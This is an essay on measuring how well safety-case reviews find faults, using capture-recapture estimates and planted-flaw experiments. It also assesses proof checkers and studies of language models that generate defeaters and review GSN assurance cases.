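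Expertise could matter more in safety reviews than it did in these experiments. The BMJ team chose papers on general topics so that no reviewer would need special knowledge, and Porter and Votta acknowledge that industrial reviewers may know more about the systems they inspect than the students they tested did. Ladkin's objection to the vertical separation case shows what such knowledge can contribute. But general experience doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will find more errors. The number of papers Cole's readers had published correlated only weakly (0.13) with the number of discrepancies they found.

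Access to the authors is probably the most important difference. Reviewers in these experiments had only the document, whereas a safety reviewer can ask to see the hazard log or talk to the maintenance staff. QNX found problems by asking its programmers a better question. Access should help reviewers find more faults, but it cannot help with a faulty step that they never think to ask about.

Higher stakes could make safety reviewers either more or less likely to find errors than the participants in these experiments. The BMJ reviewers were unpaid, and missing a planted flaw put no one in danger. A nuclear inspector has stronger reasons to be careful. But a safety reviewer may also work for a company that wants the project approved and launched on time, a pressure that volunteers in an experiment don't face. The Nimrod's independent adviser was careless despite the stakes.

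The flaws in a safety case may also differ from those in the BMJ papers, which had nine major flaws each and were worse than anything the journal would normally send out. A safety case that has been through internal review may have only one or two serious faults left, and they will tend to be the ones that careful colleagues missed. A reviewer who expects the document to be sound may also read it less suspiciously than someone who has just found three major flaws in it. But a reviewer who finds one serious fault in an otherwise good case has less reason to stop looking, because one fault may not be enough to reject it.

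## Measuring how much a review misses

After a safety review, the organisation that asked for it knows which faults the reviewers reported but not how many they missed. Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real safety case, but the organisation can estimate how many its reviewers miss by comparing the faults that independent reviewers find in the same case, or by testing reviewers on a document with planted flaws.

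### Estimating the total from what two reviewers share

The comparison method comes from biology. To estimate how many animals live in a wood, biologists trap some, mark them and let them go. Then they trap again and count how many of the second catch are marked. If most are, the first catch must have included most of the population. Software engineers apply the same reasoning to inspections, with faults in place of animals.

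Suppose Reviewer A finds 20 faults in a safety case. Reviewer B, working separately, finds 15, and 10 of these are also on A's list. A therefore found two-thirds of the faults B found. If the faults B found are a fair sample of all the faults, A probably found about two-thirds of the total, which would make the total about 30. Together they found 25 different faults, so they probably missed about five.

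If a and b are the numbers each reviewer found and m is the number both found, this estimate is ab/m. It breaks down when the reviewers have no faults in common, because nobody can divide by zero, and it can be biased when the numbers are small. A formula by the statistician Chapman corrects for this:

N = (a + 1)(b + 1)/(m + 1) − 1.

For the example, it gives 21 × 16/11 − 1, or about 30 again. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) compared six estimators for software inspections and recommended this one, partly because it always produces an estimate.

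The formula can still give a useless estimate. In the Opalinus Clay case, A found two faults that both reviewers upheld and B found none, so the formula gives 3 × 1/1 − 1 = 2. Because B found no faults to compare with A's, this estimate is no evidence of how much A missed, even though it implies that A found everything.

### Applying the formula to the 2006 counts

Greenwell and colleagues used two reviewers to find more faults, not to estimate how many remained. They did not report the figures in the last column of this table, which come from applying Chapman's formula to their published tallies.

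| Safety case | A found | B found | Both found | Found in total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation, counting every instance | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 | 60 |
| Vertical separation, counting the repeated inference once | 12 | 4 | 1 | 15 | 32 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 | 19 |

By these figures, the reviewers found about half the faults in the vertical separation case and three-quarters of those in the whole-airspace study, but there are several reasons to treat the figures with caution.

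The estimate of 60 depends heavily on A's decision to stop marking the repeated inference. If A had marked all 15 instances, as B did, A's total would have been 26, the reviewers would have had 15 faults in common, and the estimate would have been 31, with no change to the safety case or to either reviewer's understanding of it. The formula assumes that reviewers didn't notice the faults they didn't report, but A had noticed the repeated inference.

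Counting the inference once avoids that problem but leaves only one shared fault. If A and B had still found 12 and 4 faults, the estimate would be 21 with two in common and 64 with none. A single fault can halve or double the estimate, which makes it a very poor guide to how many faults the case contains.

The overlap also depends on what counts as the same fault, since one bad step can fit several labels, as Graydon notes. If two reviewers name the same fault differently, counting it as two faults would make the overlap too small and the estimate too high. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) analysed inspections in which two people merged duplicate reports before anyone counted them.

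False alarms that remain after the reviewers' discussion also raise the estimate. If two of the six faults that only A reported in the whole-airspace study were really sound reasoning, the estimate would fall from 19 to 15.

### When some faults are easier to see than others

The formula assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to find every fault. Suppose a safety case has 20 obvious faults and 20 obscure ones, and each of two reviewers finds 90% of the obvious faults and 10% of the obscure ones. Each will find about 20 faults, and about 16 of these will be the same. The formula then gives a total of about 24, which is about the number they have found between them. They would conclude that they had found nearly all the faults, when about 16 were still in the document.

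El-Emam and Laitenberger measured this effect by simulating inspections of a document with 30 faults. They ran 1,000 simulated inspections for each of 48 combinations of faults and inspectors. When both inspectors had a 30% chance of finding any given fault, the median estimate from Chapman's formula was about 26, but single estimates varied widely, with the middle half covering a range of about 13 faults. When each inspector had a 45% chance of finding each of ten easy faults but only a 5% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones, the median estimate was about 13, less than half the true number.

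Faults in safety arguments surely differ in how visible they are, so the estimates from the 2006 counts could be too low. They could also be too high, because inspectors who specialise in different types of fault will find fewer of the same faults, as Briand and colleagues note. The two reviewers had different backgrounds, so the small overlap in what they found may partly reflect different interests. Nobody knows which effect was larger, so the estimates illustrate the method but are not findings about the safety cases.

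Giving each software inspector a different scenario helped teams find more faults, but El-Emam and Laitenberger advise against having inspectors look for different faults when a team intends to use the formula. A safety team could have two members read the whole case independently and compare their lists of faults to make the estimate before they start on separate scenarios.

More reviewers would also help. Briand and colleagues tested the estimators on real inspections of requirements documents, including some from NASA, and found them inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. The estimators usually underestimated the total number of defects, which is dangerous in a safety review because people may think fewer defects remain than actually do.

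El-Emam and Laitenberger were more optimistic about using two inspectors because they asked instead whether the estimate would lead to the right decision about reinspecting the document. An inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. If inspectors find 20 of 30 faults, an estimate of 24 total faults implies that they found 83% rather than 67%, but either figure meets an organisation's requirement of 57%.

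In El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulations, the formula did less well when inspectors missed most faults. When each inspector had a 30% chance of finding each fault, it led to the right decision only 43% of the time under the 57% standard. They compared this with never inspecting again, which would have been right 19% of the time. But always inspecting again would have been right the other 81% of the time. A safety organisation that suspects its reviewers perform at this level would do better to commission another review without using the formula.

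### Designing a test with planted flaws

Planting flaws can also help estimate how many flaws a real document contains. Briand and colleagues trace the idea to Mills, who in 1972 proposed adding artificial defects to software before testing it. If reviewers find five of ten planted flaws and eight natural ones, and both kinds are equally visible, they have probably found about half of the natural flaws, so the document has about 16 natural flaws. This is the overlap method, with the planted flaws serving as the marked animals. Briand and colleagues cite critics who argued that planted software defects were much easier to find than natural ones. If the same is true of safety arguments, the estimate will be too low.

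Planting flaws in a safety case that people are about to rely on would also be risky, because somebody might forget to remove one. A separate test document avoids this risk and lets an organisation compare reviewers or methods. A fair test takes more preparation than inserting mistakes and counting how many the reviewers find.

The experimenters first need an answer key that states what a reviewer must report to get credit for each flaw. They should write it before anyone reviews the document and ask specialists who did not write the flaws to confirm that each one is a flaw. The entries below are invented.

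| Passage in the test document | Status | Counts as reporting a fault here | Does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of the pump's old software support a claim about the new version | Planted flaw | "Nothing shows that the old results still apply" | "More testing would be useful" |
| Two alarms each passed a test alone, so both will not fail together | Planted flaw | "One power failure could disable both" | "The section on alarms is unclear" |
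| Working sensors recorded every dose, and a full search of the records found none over the limit | Sound control passage | "Finding no overdoses proves nothing" (a false alarm) | "Please give the date of the last sensor check" |

Control passages are sound reasoning that a careless reviewer might mistake for a fallacy, and they let experimenters count false alarms. Experimenters can include them efficiently by writing a sound and a flawed version of each passage, then preparing two documents so that every passage is flawed in one and sound in the other. Half the reviewers get one document and half get the other. If many reviewers object to both versions of a passage, they are probably reacting to its subject or wording rather than to the planted flaw.

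To test a catalogue of fallacies, experimenters should randomly assign reviewers to a group that uses the catalogue or a control group. If reviewers chose their group, the people most interested in logic might all choose the catalogue. Both groups need the same total time, including training, because otherwise the catalogue group could do better just by spending longer on the task.

Whoever scores the reports should not know which group a reviewer was in. This takes more than removing names, because a comment such as "fallacious composition" suggests that its writer had the catalogue. An assistant can rewrite such labels in plain words before scoring. Two people should then score each report independently, and the experimenters should publish how often the two scorers agreed.

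Reviewers will probably also find real flaws that nobody planted. The experimenters need to decide beforehand how to treat these, or they may choose the rule that favours the method they like. A reasonable rule is to send every report that doesn't match a planted flaw to a panel that doesn't know which group it came from, and have the panel classify it as a real flaw, a false alarm or a matter of opinion. The experimenters then report the unplanted flaws separately. Adding them to the answer key would inflate the detection rate, because the key would gain only flaws that somebody had found.

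### How many flaws and reviewers a test needs

A reviewer who finds three of ten planted flaws has a detection rate of 30%, but ten flaws are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) runs from about 11% to 60%, so the reviewer could be missing almost nine in ten flaws or finding more than half. If the reviewer found 30 of 100 comparable flaws, the interval would narrow to about 22% to 40%, but few people would agree to take a test that long.

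A reviewer who accepts all ten sound passages might still raise false alarms on as many as a quarter of such passages in the long run, by the same calculation as for the insulin pump's 400 tests.

A comparison between two groups can pool the results of many reviewers. Suppose that reviewers without a catalogue find 30% of the flaws, and the experimenters want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45% at the usual 5% significance level. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two rates. The number of flaw judgements needed in each group, where a judgement is one reviewer finding or missing one flaw, is about

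7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2475) / 0.0225 ≈ 160.

If every judgement were independent, 16 reviewers per group with ten flaws each would be enough. But a reviewer's care or tiredness is likely to affect their results on most of the flaws, so ten judgements from one person contain less information than ten from different people. If r is the correlation between one reviewer's results on different flaws, and each reviewer faces k flaws, the experimenters must multiply the number of judgements by 1 + (k − 1)r. With ten flaws and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 304 judgements, or about 30 reviewers.

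A correlation of 0.1 between a reviewer's results on different flaws is plausible. At the BMJ, untrained reviewers found an average of 2.58 of nine flaws, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If their results on the nine flaws had been independent and the flaws equally easy to find, the standard deviation would have been about 1.36. The extra variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12. Safety reviewers may differ more from one another, and a correlation of 0.3 would raise the number of reviewers needed in each group to about 59.

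Planting more flaws can only partly make up for having fewer reviewers. With a correlation of 0.1, doubling the flaws from 10 to 20 reduces the number of reviewers needed from 30 to 23 per group, and no number of flaws would bring it below 16. The extra flaws would also lengthen the test or make the document implausibly bad. But with very few flaws, the result would depend too much on which ones the experimenters chose, however many reviewers took part. Using several test documents with different flaws would reduce this dependence somewhat.

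### What a second reviewer adds

Two reviewers who each find 30% of the flaws will usually find less than 60% between them, because they will find some of the same ones. If their results are independent, the chance that both miss a given flaw is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so together they should find 51%. They will also produce more false alarms than one reviewer would. If each objects to 10% of the sound passages, again independently, between them they should object to 19%.

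Reviewers' results are unlikely to be independent in this sense, because some flaws are hard for every reviewer to find. Throughout the table, each reviewer finds 30% of the flaws on average, and only how much the flaws vary in difficulty changes.

| Number of reviewers | Every flaw: 30% chance | Half the flaws: 50% chance; half: 10% | Half the flaws: 60% chance; half: no chance |
|---|---|---|---|
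| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 47% | 42% |
| 4 | 76% | 64% | 49% |
| 8 | 94% | 78% | 50% |

In the last column, reviewers after the fourth find almost nothing new. All eight have the same blind spot, perhaps because none of them knows that collision-avoidance equipment can contribute to a collision. A ninth reviewer with different knowledge could find more than the previous four did. Reviewers who complement each other can do better than independent ones. If one finds 30% of the faults, all in the logic, and the other finds 30%, all in the engineering, together they find 60%.

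El-Emam and Laitenberger cite an experiment by Porter and colleagues in which two inspectors of program code found significantly more defects than one, but four found little more than two. This would happen if inspectors tended to miss the same defects, although the experiment concerned code and not safety arguments.

A planted-flaw test can directly measure the benefit of a second reviewer. If 30 people review the same document separately, the experimenters can group their reports into 435 different pairs and count the flaws each pair found between them. If the average is well below the number expected for reviewers whose misses are independent, the organisation should look for reviewers with different backgrounds before it pays for more of the same kind.

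### Graydon's proposed experiments

In 2015, Graydon proposed five assessments that use volunteers to investigate whether writing safety arguments in formal logic is worthwhile. The assessments would also provide information about ordinary reviews.

| Question | What the volunteers would do | What the experimenters would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Would automatic checking help reviewers? | One group looks for informal fallacies only, the other for formal ones as well | Time taken, and formal fallacies missed |
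| How much work is formalisation? | Translate an ordinary argument into logic | Time taken |
| Who could still read the argument? | People from the professions that use safety cases read a formal or an ordinary version | Reading speed and comprehension |
| Would formal templates prevent mistakes? | Fill in a standard argument pattern, with or without a tool that checks the entries | Defects and time taken |
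| Would it be harder to judge whether evidence is good enough? | Judge the evidence in a formal or an ordinary argument | Time taken, and agreement between assessors |

The experiment on automatic checking would measure how often human reviewers miss formal fallacies in a safety argument, which nobody knows. It would be more useful if the experimenters also planted informal fallacies and compared how many each group found. Reviewers who no longer have to check the logic might use the time to look harder at everything else, or they might assume that a machine-checked argument is sound and read it less carefully. If they finished sooner, either outcome would look like a success in a comparison of times alone.

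Graydon suggests measuring agreement between assessors for judgements about evidence, because there may be no correct answer to compare those judgements with. Wide disagreement means that some assessors must be wrong, but assessors who agree may also all be wrong, as Graydon acknowledges. Agreement would be high, for example, if every assessor missed the same flaw.

All of these experiments need volunteers. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway discuss similar studies of software safety standards, including tests of how many planted defects people can find. They warn that results from one test document may not apply to other systems and that volunteers have too little time for full-sized documents. They suggest that companies let employees take part during working hours, as many already do for reviewing technical papers, and that a central website match people to studies.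 Two groups of 30 reviewers would need 60 working days if each reviewer gave one day, which is less time than the six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case spent on a single document.

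## What proof checkers and language models can find

Expert review is slow, so researchers have tried to automate parts of it. A proof checker can reliably test whether a conclusion follows from premises written in formal logic, but that is all it tests. A language model can generate objections to any part of a safety case written in ordinary English, though the objections may be wrong.

### The bank in the desert

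Graydon illustrates the limits of proof checking with three lines of Prolog, a programming language that draws conclusions from facts and rules. In English, they are:

1. The Desert Bank is a bank.
2. A bank is next to a river.
3. If X is a Z, and a Z is next to Y, then X is next to Y.

Prolog derives the conclusion that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The logic is valid, and the first two premises are true on their natural readings. But the Desert Bank is a business, while "bank" in the second premise means the side of a river. Logicians call this fallacy equivocation.

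A programmer could prevent the false conclusion by writing "bank1" for the business and "bank2" for the riverside, but would have to notice the fallacy without the checker's help to know that two symbols were needed.

The same thing can happen with less obvious words. Suppose the engineers who test a pump count a "failure" only when the pump stops, while the hospital also counts any wrong dose. An author could take "the pump had no failures" from the engineers and "a pump with no failures gives the right dose" from the hospital, and prove that the pump gives the right dose even if it ran all year at twice that dose.

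### Graydon's recount of the 45 faults

Graydon surveyed 20 papers that proposed writing assurance arguments, or parts of them, in a formal notation. None offered substantial evidence of a benefit. Only one tried to show that safety arguments contain errors a machine could catch, and it relied on the 45 faults that Greenwell and colleagues had found in three safety cases.

Graydon therefore examined those faults by type and concluded that no type was strictly formal. The table gives his counts and summarises why a proof checker could miss each type.

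| Type of fault | Number | Why a checker could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | The author can add a rule that makes the wrong reasons count |
| Fallacious use of language | 10 | People still define the symbols in ordinary words |
| Omission of key evidence | 5 | The checker has no information about what evidence the claim needs |
| Red herring | 5 | The author can add a rule that makes irrelevant material count |
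| Hasty generalisation | 4 | The checker can't tell whether a list of cases is complete |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | The author can still attach evidence to a premise it doesn't support |
| Fallacious composition | 2 | The checker has no information about how the parts interact |

For example, an author could write the rule "if the code has been reviewed and has passed its unit tests, it meets its deadlines". A unit test runs one small piece of a program by itself, so it may provide no evidence about whether the whole system responds in time. But a proof checker will accept the conclusion once the rule is among the premises.

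The recount shows that the 2006 study does not support formal checking. It is weaker evidence that formal fallacies are rare, because the study covered only three documents.

A checker could still find some important faults. The textbook Graydon uses lists eight formal fallacies, including circular reasoning and contradictory premises. Suppose a safety case includes the assumption that a pump always runs on mains power and, 300 pages later, the assumption that it runs on a battery in the ambulance. If the authors had written both assumptions in the same symbols, a checker would find the contradiction however far apart they were.

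Whether a proof checker would help depends on how often human reviewers miss formal fallacies. Graydon points out that the 2006 study shows people overlooking informal fallacies, and that nobody had measured how well they spot formal ones.

### Rushby's case for saving experts' time

John Rushby has made the best-known case for formal checking. As Graydon describes it, Rushby would translate the parts of a safety argument that can be formalised into logic and leave the rest to people. Experts would then have more time for the parts that need judgement.

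When a claim depends on a document being adequate, reviewers would read the document and, if satisfied, add a premise that it is adequate. The software would then work out what follows. Reviewers could also remove a premise to see which claims no longer hold, which would help them decide which objections the authors must answer. Rushby had some reason to think that people miss logical errors, because theorem provers (programs that construct and check proofs) had found subtle flaws in his own work.

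Graydon replies that experts can't safely review only the informal parts, because a premise may look harmless until one sees how the argument uses it. One of his examples is a measured running time that holds only if nothing interrupts the program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pump's software takes 4 milliseconds to check a sensor and must finish within 5. The measurement is accurate, and a proof checker will confirm that 4 is less than 5. But if another task can interrupt the software for 2 milliseconds, the check may take 6. To find this problem, a reviewer has to follow the number from the test report into the formal proof, which uses up some of the time Rushby hoped to save.

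Formal notation also limits who can read the argument, because managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors may never have studied symbolic logic. Graydon mentions a security project that put a formal argument on top of informal ones. Some of its industrial partners saw no use for the formal part and wanted to go straight to the informal arguments.

People can also make mistakes when they write the formal rules. Graydon noticed that one team's formal version of GSN did not allow a goal to support another goal directly, although GSN does. A program that enforced this rule would report errors in valid diagrams.

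Rushby treated the benefit as a hypothesis and called for experiments. Graydon credits him as the only researcher in the survey to say so candidly. The two disagree about how promising the idea is, but both think somebody should test it.

### Checking how an author divides a claim

A later tool, ForeMoSt, has a narrower scope. It uses the theorem prover Lean to check strategies, the steps that divide a claim into supporting claims.

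Suppose an author claims that a pump never exceeds its dose limit, and supports this with one claim about continuous delivery and another about doses on demand. Let M be the set of operating modes in the engineers' model of the pump, and let P(m) mean that the limit holds in mode m. The argument is

P(continuous) and P(on demand); M = {continuous, on demand}; therefore P(m) for every m in M.

If the model also has a mode for filling the tube before use, the second premise is false and the theorem prover can't complete the proof. The author then knows a mode is missing. A human reviewer might notice the omission if there were only three modes, but probably not if there were 300.

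A proof checker is well suited to checking whether the supporting claims cover every mode in the model, because the question has a yes-or-no answer. But the proof can't show that the model includes every mode of the real pump. ForeMoSt's developers used case studies from the research literature to show that the tool can validate arguments and handle large models. Whether using the tool is worth the effort depends on how many faulty divisions reviewers would otherwise miss.

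Yuan and colleagues propose using logic to detect several informal fallacies by looking for patterns that often accompany them, which could work even if the fallacies themselves don't show in an argument's form. For fallacious composition, the program would find arguments that a system is safe because its parts are, and report a fault in any that lack a premise about how the parts interact.

If someone had translated EUROCONTROL's whole-airspace arguments into suitable symbols, this check might have drawn attention to the missing claim about handovers. But an author could satisfy it by adding an unsupported premise about interactions. In Yuan and colleagues' example, the required premise is that the parts do not interact at all. The parts of an aircraft engine's controller are supposed to interact, so an author would have to write something false to pass the check. A sound argument would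 say that none of the interactions is hazardous.

Yuan and colleagues suggest detecting appeals to improper authority with a database that lists each authority's field of expertise. A program could then flag an electrical standard cited in support of a claim about software. Somebody would have to build and update the database, but reviewers could reuse it for many safety cases.

### Finding evidence missing from a plan

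Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez, in *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations*, describe a tool that looks for omitted evidence before anyone has an argument to review. It is for arguments that a company has planned its work as a standard requires. Engineers first build a model of the development process, listing its tasks, documents and staff roles. The tool then works in four steps:

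1. It collects the evidence recorded for each part of the process, such as the qualifications of the person in a role.
2. It collects the requirements for that part.
3. It compares the two and reports any requirement without matching evidence.
4. It recommends what to add.

The engineers supply the evidence or explain why they left it out, then run the check again. When the tool finds nothing more, other software generates the safety argument from the corrected model.

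Ul Muram and colleagues demonstrate this on a plan for software that controls a satellite's orientation and orbit. The tool reported sufficient evidence for three staff roles. For a fourth, it found no record of a university degree or of experience with three software products. For the development team leader, it found no evidence of any skills. A program can compare every entry in a long list of qualifications, where a human reviewer could easily overlook such a gap.

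The tool can find only omissions from a list someone has supplied. The space standard in this example doesn't specify what skills each role requires, so Ul Muram and colleagues took the requirements for one role from a railway standard and those for the other roles from industry. If nobody had listed knowledge of radiation damage as a requirement, the tool would not report that it was missing. The published algorithm also tests whether the requirement and the evidence are equal, so it might reject "MSc in engineering" as evidence of a "university degree".

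The paper says that the generated arguments are free from this fallacy. It would be more accurate to say that they contain an entry for everything on the list, since a certificate may be out of date and an engineer might give a poor reason for leaving one out. The paper illustrates the method with this one plan and does not measure how many omissions the method finds or misses.

### An early test with GPT-3.5

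Language models can process an argument without anyone first translating it into symbols. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, could identify the same defeaters as human analysts. They used 61 claims from an assurance case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and six claims about a drone's battery. Analysts had recorded 103 defeaters for the collider claims and 20 for the battery claims.

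The model was prompted to act as an expert safety analyst and list every defeater for a claim. It received one claim at a time, with no other information about the system. Two people then compared its answers with the analysts' and classed each known defeater as a complete match, a partial match or a miss.

For both systems, the model completely matched more than half of the known defeaters and partially matched more than a third. It missed 17 of the 123. The detection rate is therefore between just over half and about 86%, depending on how much a partial match counts. A match is partial if, for example, an analyst doubts whether the monitor's readings are correct and the model's output mentions only that the sensors may need calibrating, which is one possible cause of incorrect readings.

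The model had trouble with defeaters that challenged an unstated assumption. One claim about the collider was that the system would react to the loss of a 10-megahertz signal. An analyst had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one might be mistaken for it, but the model treated the choice of signal as given.

When Gohar and colleagues asked for more defeaters for the drone, the model produced five that they considered new and feasible. One was that the drone might drain its battery dodging interference such as bird attacks, which do happen. The model also repeated itself and proposed far-fetched problems, such as budget constraints. Gohar and colleagues do not say how many such suggestions it made, so we can't calculate a false alarm rate.

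This experiment tested whether the model could generate doubts, which is only part of a review. The model was not given the evidence for a claim or the argument around it, so it could not check whether the authors had already answered a doubt or whether one step followed from another. The 123 defeaters were reasons for doubt that the analysts had thought of, not planted flaws, and a good safety case can contain many such doubts along with answers to them.

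### The 171 defeaters from GPT-4

In a larger study in 2024, Viger and colleagues used GPT-4 to write defeaters for parts of two assurance cases, one for a cruise control that keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front and one for the CERN protection system. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) describes the study and reanalyses its results. It gives the number of defeaters as 171 in one place and 172 in others, with 75 for the cruise control and 97 for CERN.

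Each defeater had to include the problem, its location in the argument and why it mattered. Two reviewers, working with experts on the systems, scored each part separately. A part scored 0 if it was absent or did not follow the instructions, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable.

One defeater for the car was that the effectiveness of its "black box" radar and machine learning was uncertain, because nobody could predict failures without understanding how the system worked inside. It scored 1 for what was wrong, because the doubt was vague; 0 for where, because it didn't identify a claim; and 2 for why. A defeater for CERN was that the case relied entirely on one system to detect stray particles. It scored 2 for what, 2 for where and 1 for why.

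Rohlinger and colleagues measured how well the two reviewers agreed, using Cohen's kappa. If p is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree and c is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c).

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where the problem lies | 0.44 | 0.33 |
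| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

In the cruise control case, the two reviewers gave 42 of the 75 defeaters (56%) the same score on why the problem mattered. Both gave mostly 2s, so they would have agreed on about 57% by chance, which puts kappa slightly below zero.

In both cases, each reviewer gave full marks for this part to at least two-thirds of GPT-4's defeaters, but often not to the same ones. The published totals imply that both reviewers gave full marks to only about half of the defeaters in each case, 36 or 37 of the 75 for cruise control and 49 or 50 of the 97 for CERN.

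A defeater can get full marks from both reviewers without describing a fault in the case, because the scores measure whether it is specific and reasonable. For example, a doubt about relying on one detector can be reasonable even if there is strong evidence that the detector works. The study therefore gives some indication of how often GPT-4 writes a sensible objection, but not of what share of the existing faults it finds.

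Rohlinger and colleagues also cite Graydon, who observed in 2025 that work of this kind redefines defeaters as hazards or failure conditions, which differ from flaws in logic. He suggested that a general search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis.

### Scoring the defeaters automatically

Since human scoring takes time and the reviewers disagreed, Rohlinger and colleagues tried to automate the scoring. Their program represents each defeater's text as 768 numbers, and one version adds measures of how closely the text matches the assurance case. They trained it mainly on defeaters the two reviewers had scored alike, then tested it on 42 cruise control and 50 CERN defeaters whose scores the reviewers had disagreed on.

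The reported average F1 score is 0.84. F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of correct answers found, and a perfect score is 1. But this figure seems to count a prediction as right if it matches either reviewer, which makes the test very easy. For example, if one reviewer gives a 1 and the other a 2, a prediction of either score would count as right.

The published scores and kappas imply that a program that gave every defeater a 2 for why it mattered, without processing the text, would have matched at least one reviewer on 40 of the 42 cruise control defeaters and 48 of the 50 CERN defeaters. The version that Rohlinger and colleagues examine most closely gave nearly every defeater a 2 (40 of 42 for cruise control and 46 of 50 for CERN).

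The program did much worse when compared with each reviewer separately. Its kappas for why the problem mattered ranged from −0.09 to 0.10, about what chance would produce. Its kappas for what was wrong were 0.34 with both reviewers on cruise control, but only 0.07 and −0.06 on CERN.

Rohlinger and colleagues argue that the program reduces subjectivity, because it agrees with each reviewer better than the reviewers agree with each other. This is nearly always true on the disputed defeaters, but they had selected those defeaters because the reviewers disagreed. The reviewers' kappa for why cruise control problems mattered was −0.50 in this set, so random scores would also have agreed with each reviewer better than the reviewers agreed with each other.

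An automatic scorer would give the same defeater the same score every time, which human reviewers may not do. But it learns from human scores, so it would repeat any mistakes the reviewers shared. Rohlinger and colleagues acknowledge that their test sets are small and that the program can miss important facts about a particular system, so for now somebody still has to read the defeaters.

### Language models as reviewers of GSN cases

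Yu and colleagues come closer to testing a whole review. They gave language models complete GSN arguments, rewritten as structured text, and asked for reviews based on the first four stages of Kelly's method. The arguments included ones for Baidu's self-driving software, a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief, and the security of a messaging server.

They tested four models released in 2024 and 2025 with three kinds of prompt:

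- A basic prompt explained GSN and the stage of review.
- A step-by-step prompt also told the model to name each issue, describe it and suggest a repair.
- A prompt with an example added a different assurance case and a human review of it.

Yu and colleagues tested all 192 combinations of four cases, four stages, four models and three prompts. Because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, they ran each combination five times, producing 960 reviews.

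The researchers had no reference list of the faults in these cases, so they could not calculate detection rates. Two of them agreed on guidelines, and one then rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on how concretely it explained its findings (informativeness), how free it was from invented or nonsensical statements (coherence), and how much it would help someone developing or reviewing the case (usefulness). The table shows their published figures averaged over the four stages.

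| Model | Informativeness, with example | Coherence, with example | Usefulness, with example | Usefulness, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

When the prompt included an example, the rater found every model's reviews highly informative but only moderately useful. A review can describe an issue in detail and suggest a repair even when the issue is trivial or does not exist. The informativeness ratings may also be inflated, because the longer prompts instructed the models to explain their findings in a way that earns a high rating.

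The better prompts improved usefulness for every model, but their step-by-step instructions may also have narrowed what the models reported. With the basic prompt, three of the models could point out elements that did not follow GSN's labelling conventions, but with the longer prompts they sometimes failed to do so.

The models also gave each case an overall score for each stage of the review. These scores averaged between 2.5 and 3.75 on a scale where 1 meant perfect. On individual cases, the models agreed about as often as they would by chance, with kappas between −0.16 and 0.15, so a developer who got a good score from one model would have little reason to expect the same from another.

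### Known faults that the models missed

Yu and colleagues knew of some faults in the cases. The pump and messaging cases used the same label for more than one element, and both contained unsupported claims. The models consistently found at least half of the duplicated labels but not always all of them, and every model sometimes missed unsupported claims.

Repeated labels and claims without support should be the easiest faults to find. A short conventional program could list every one if the diagram was in a suitable format. It makes sense to run such a program first and use the language model only for questions about meaning.

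The duplicated labels also led to a false alarm. Two claims in the pump case had the label G3, one about giving too much of the drug and one about giving too little. The claim about giving too much had no support, and DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported this in one of its reviews. Gemini reported that both claims lacked support, although the case supported the claim about giving too little.

Other false alarms arose because the models lacked some of the documents. A safety case refers to test reports and analyses stored elsewhere, and Yu and colleagues could not supply these because they were not public. The models therefore reported that information was missing when the pump's developers might have had it on file. A human reviewer can make the same mistake, as Reviewer A may have done with the 22 pages of the Opalinus Clay case, but can usually ask for the document.

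All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so today's error rates may be considerably lower. But even a better model couldn't use documents it wasn't given, and rating how useful its review seems still wouldn't measure how many faults it missed.

### The work of sorting objections

Somebody has to decide which of a model's objections are right. In the study with 172 defeaters, two people each scored three parts of every defeater, making 1,032 judgements in total. The defeaters covered only nine fragments of the two assurance cases, about 19 per fragment.

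False alarms can outnumber real faults even when a model is fairly accurate. Suppose an argument has 200 steps, four of them faulty, and a model reports 75% of the faulty steps and 10% of the sound ones. It will report

(0.75 × 4) + (0.10 × 196) = 3 + 19.6,

or about 23 steps, only three of which are faulty.

That might still be worthwhile. If an expert needs ten minutes to examine a step, checking 23 takes less than four hours, while checking all 200 takes more than 33. But an expert who examines only the reported steps will miss the fourth faulty one. Yu and colleagues warn against such overreliance and say that correcting and filtering a model's reviews could also increase the cost of an assurance case.

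An expert could reduce this danger by reading the case and writing down doubts before reading the model's list. This saves less time but makes the model's list more likely to add something. GPT-3.5 listed the birds, which the drone's analysts had missed, but did not flag the choice of signal, which the collider's analysts questioned. These are only two examples, but they suggest that people and models may miss different things. An experiment with planted flaws could test this by comparing experts working alone, models working alone, and experts who receive the model's list after making their own.

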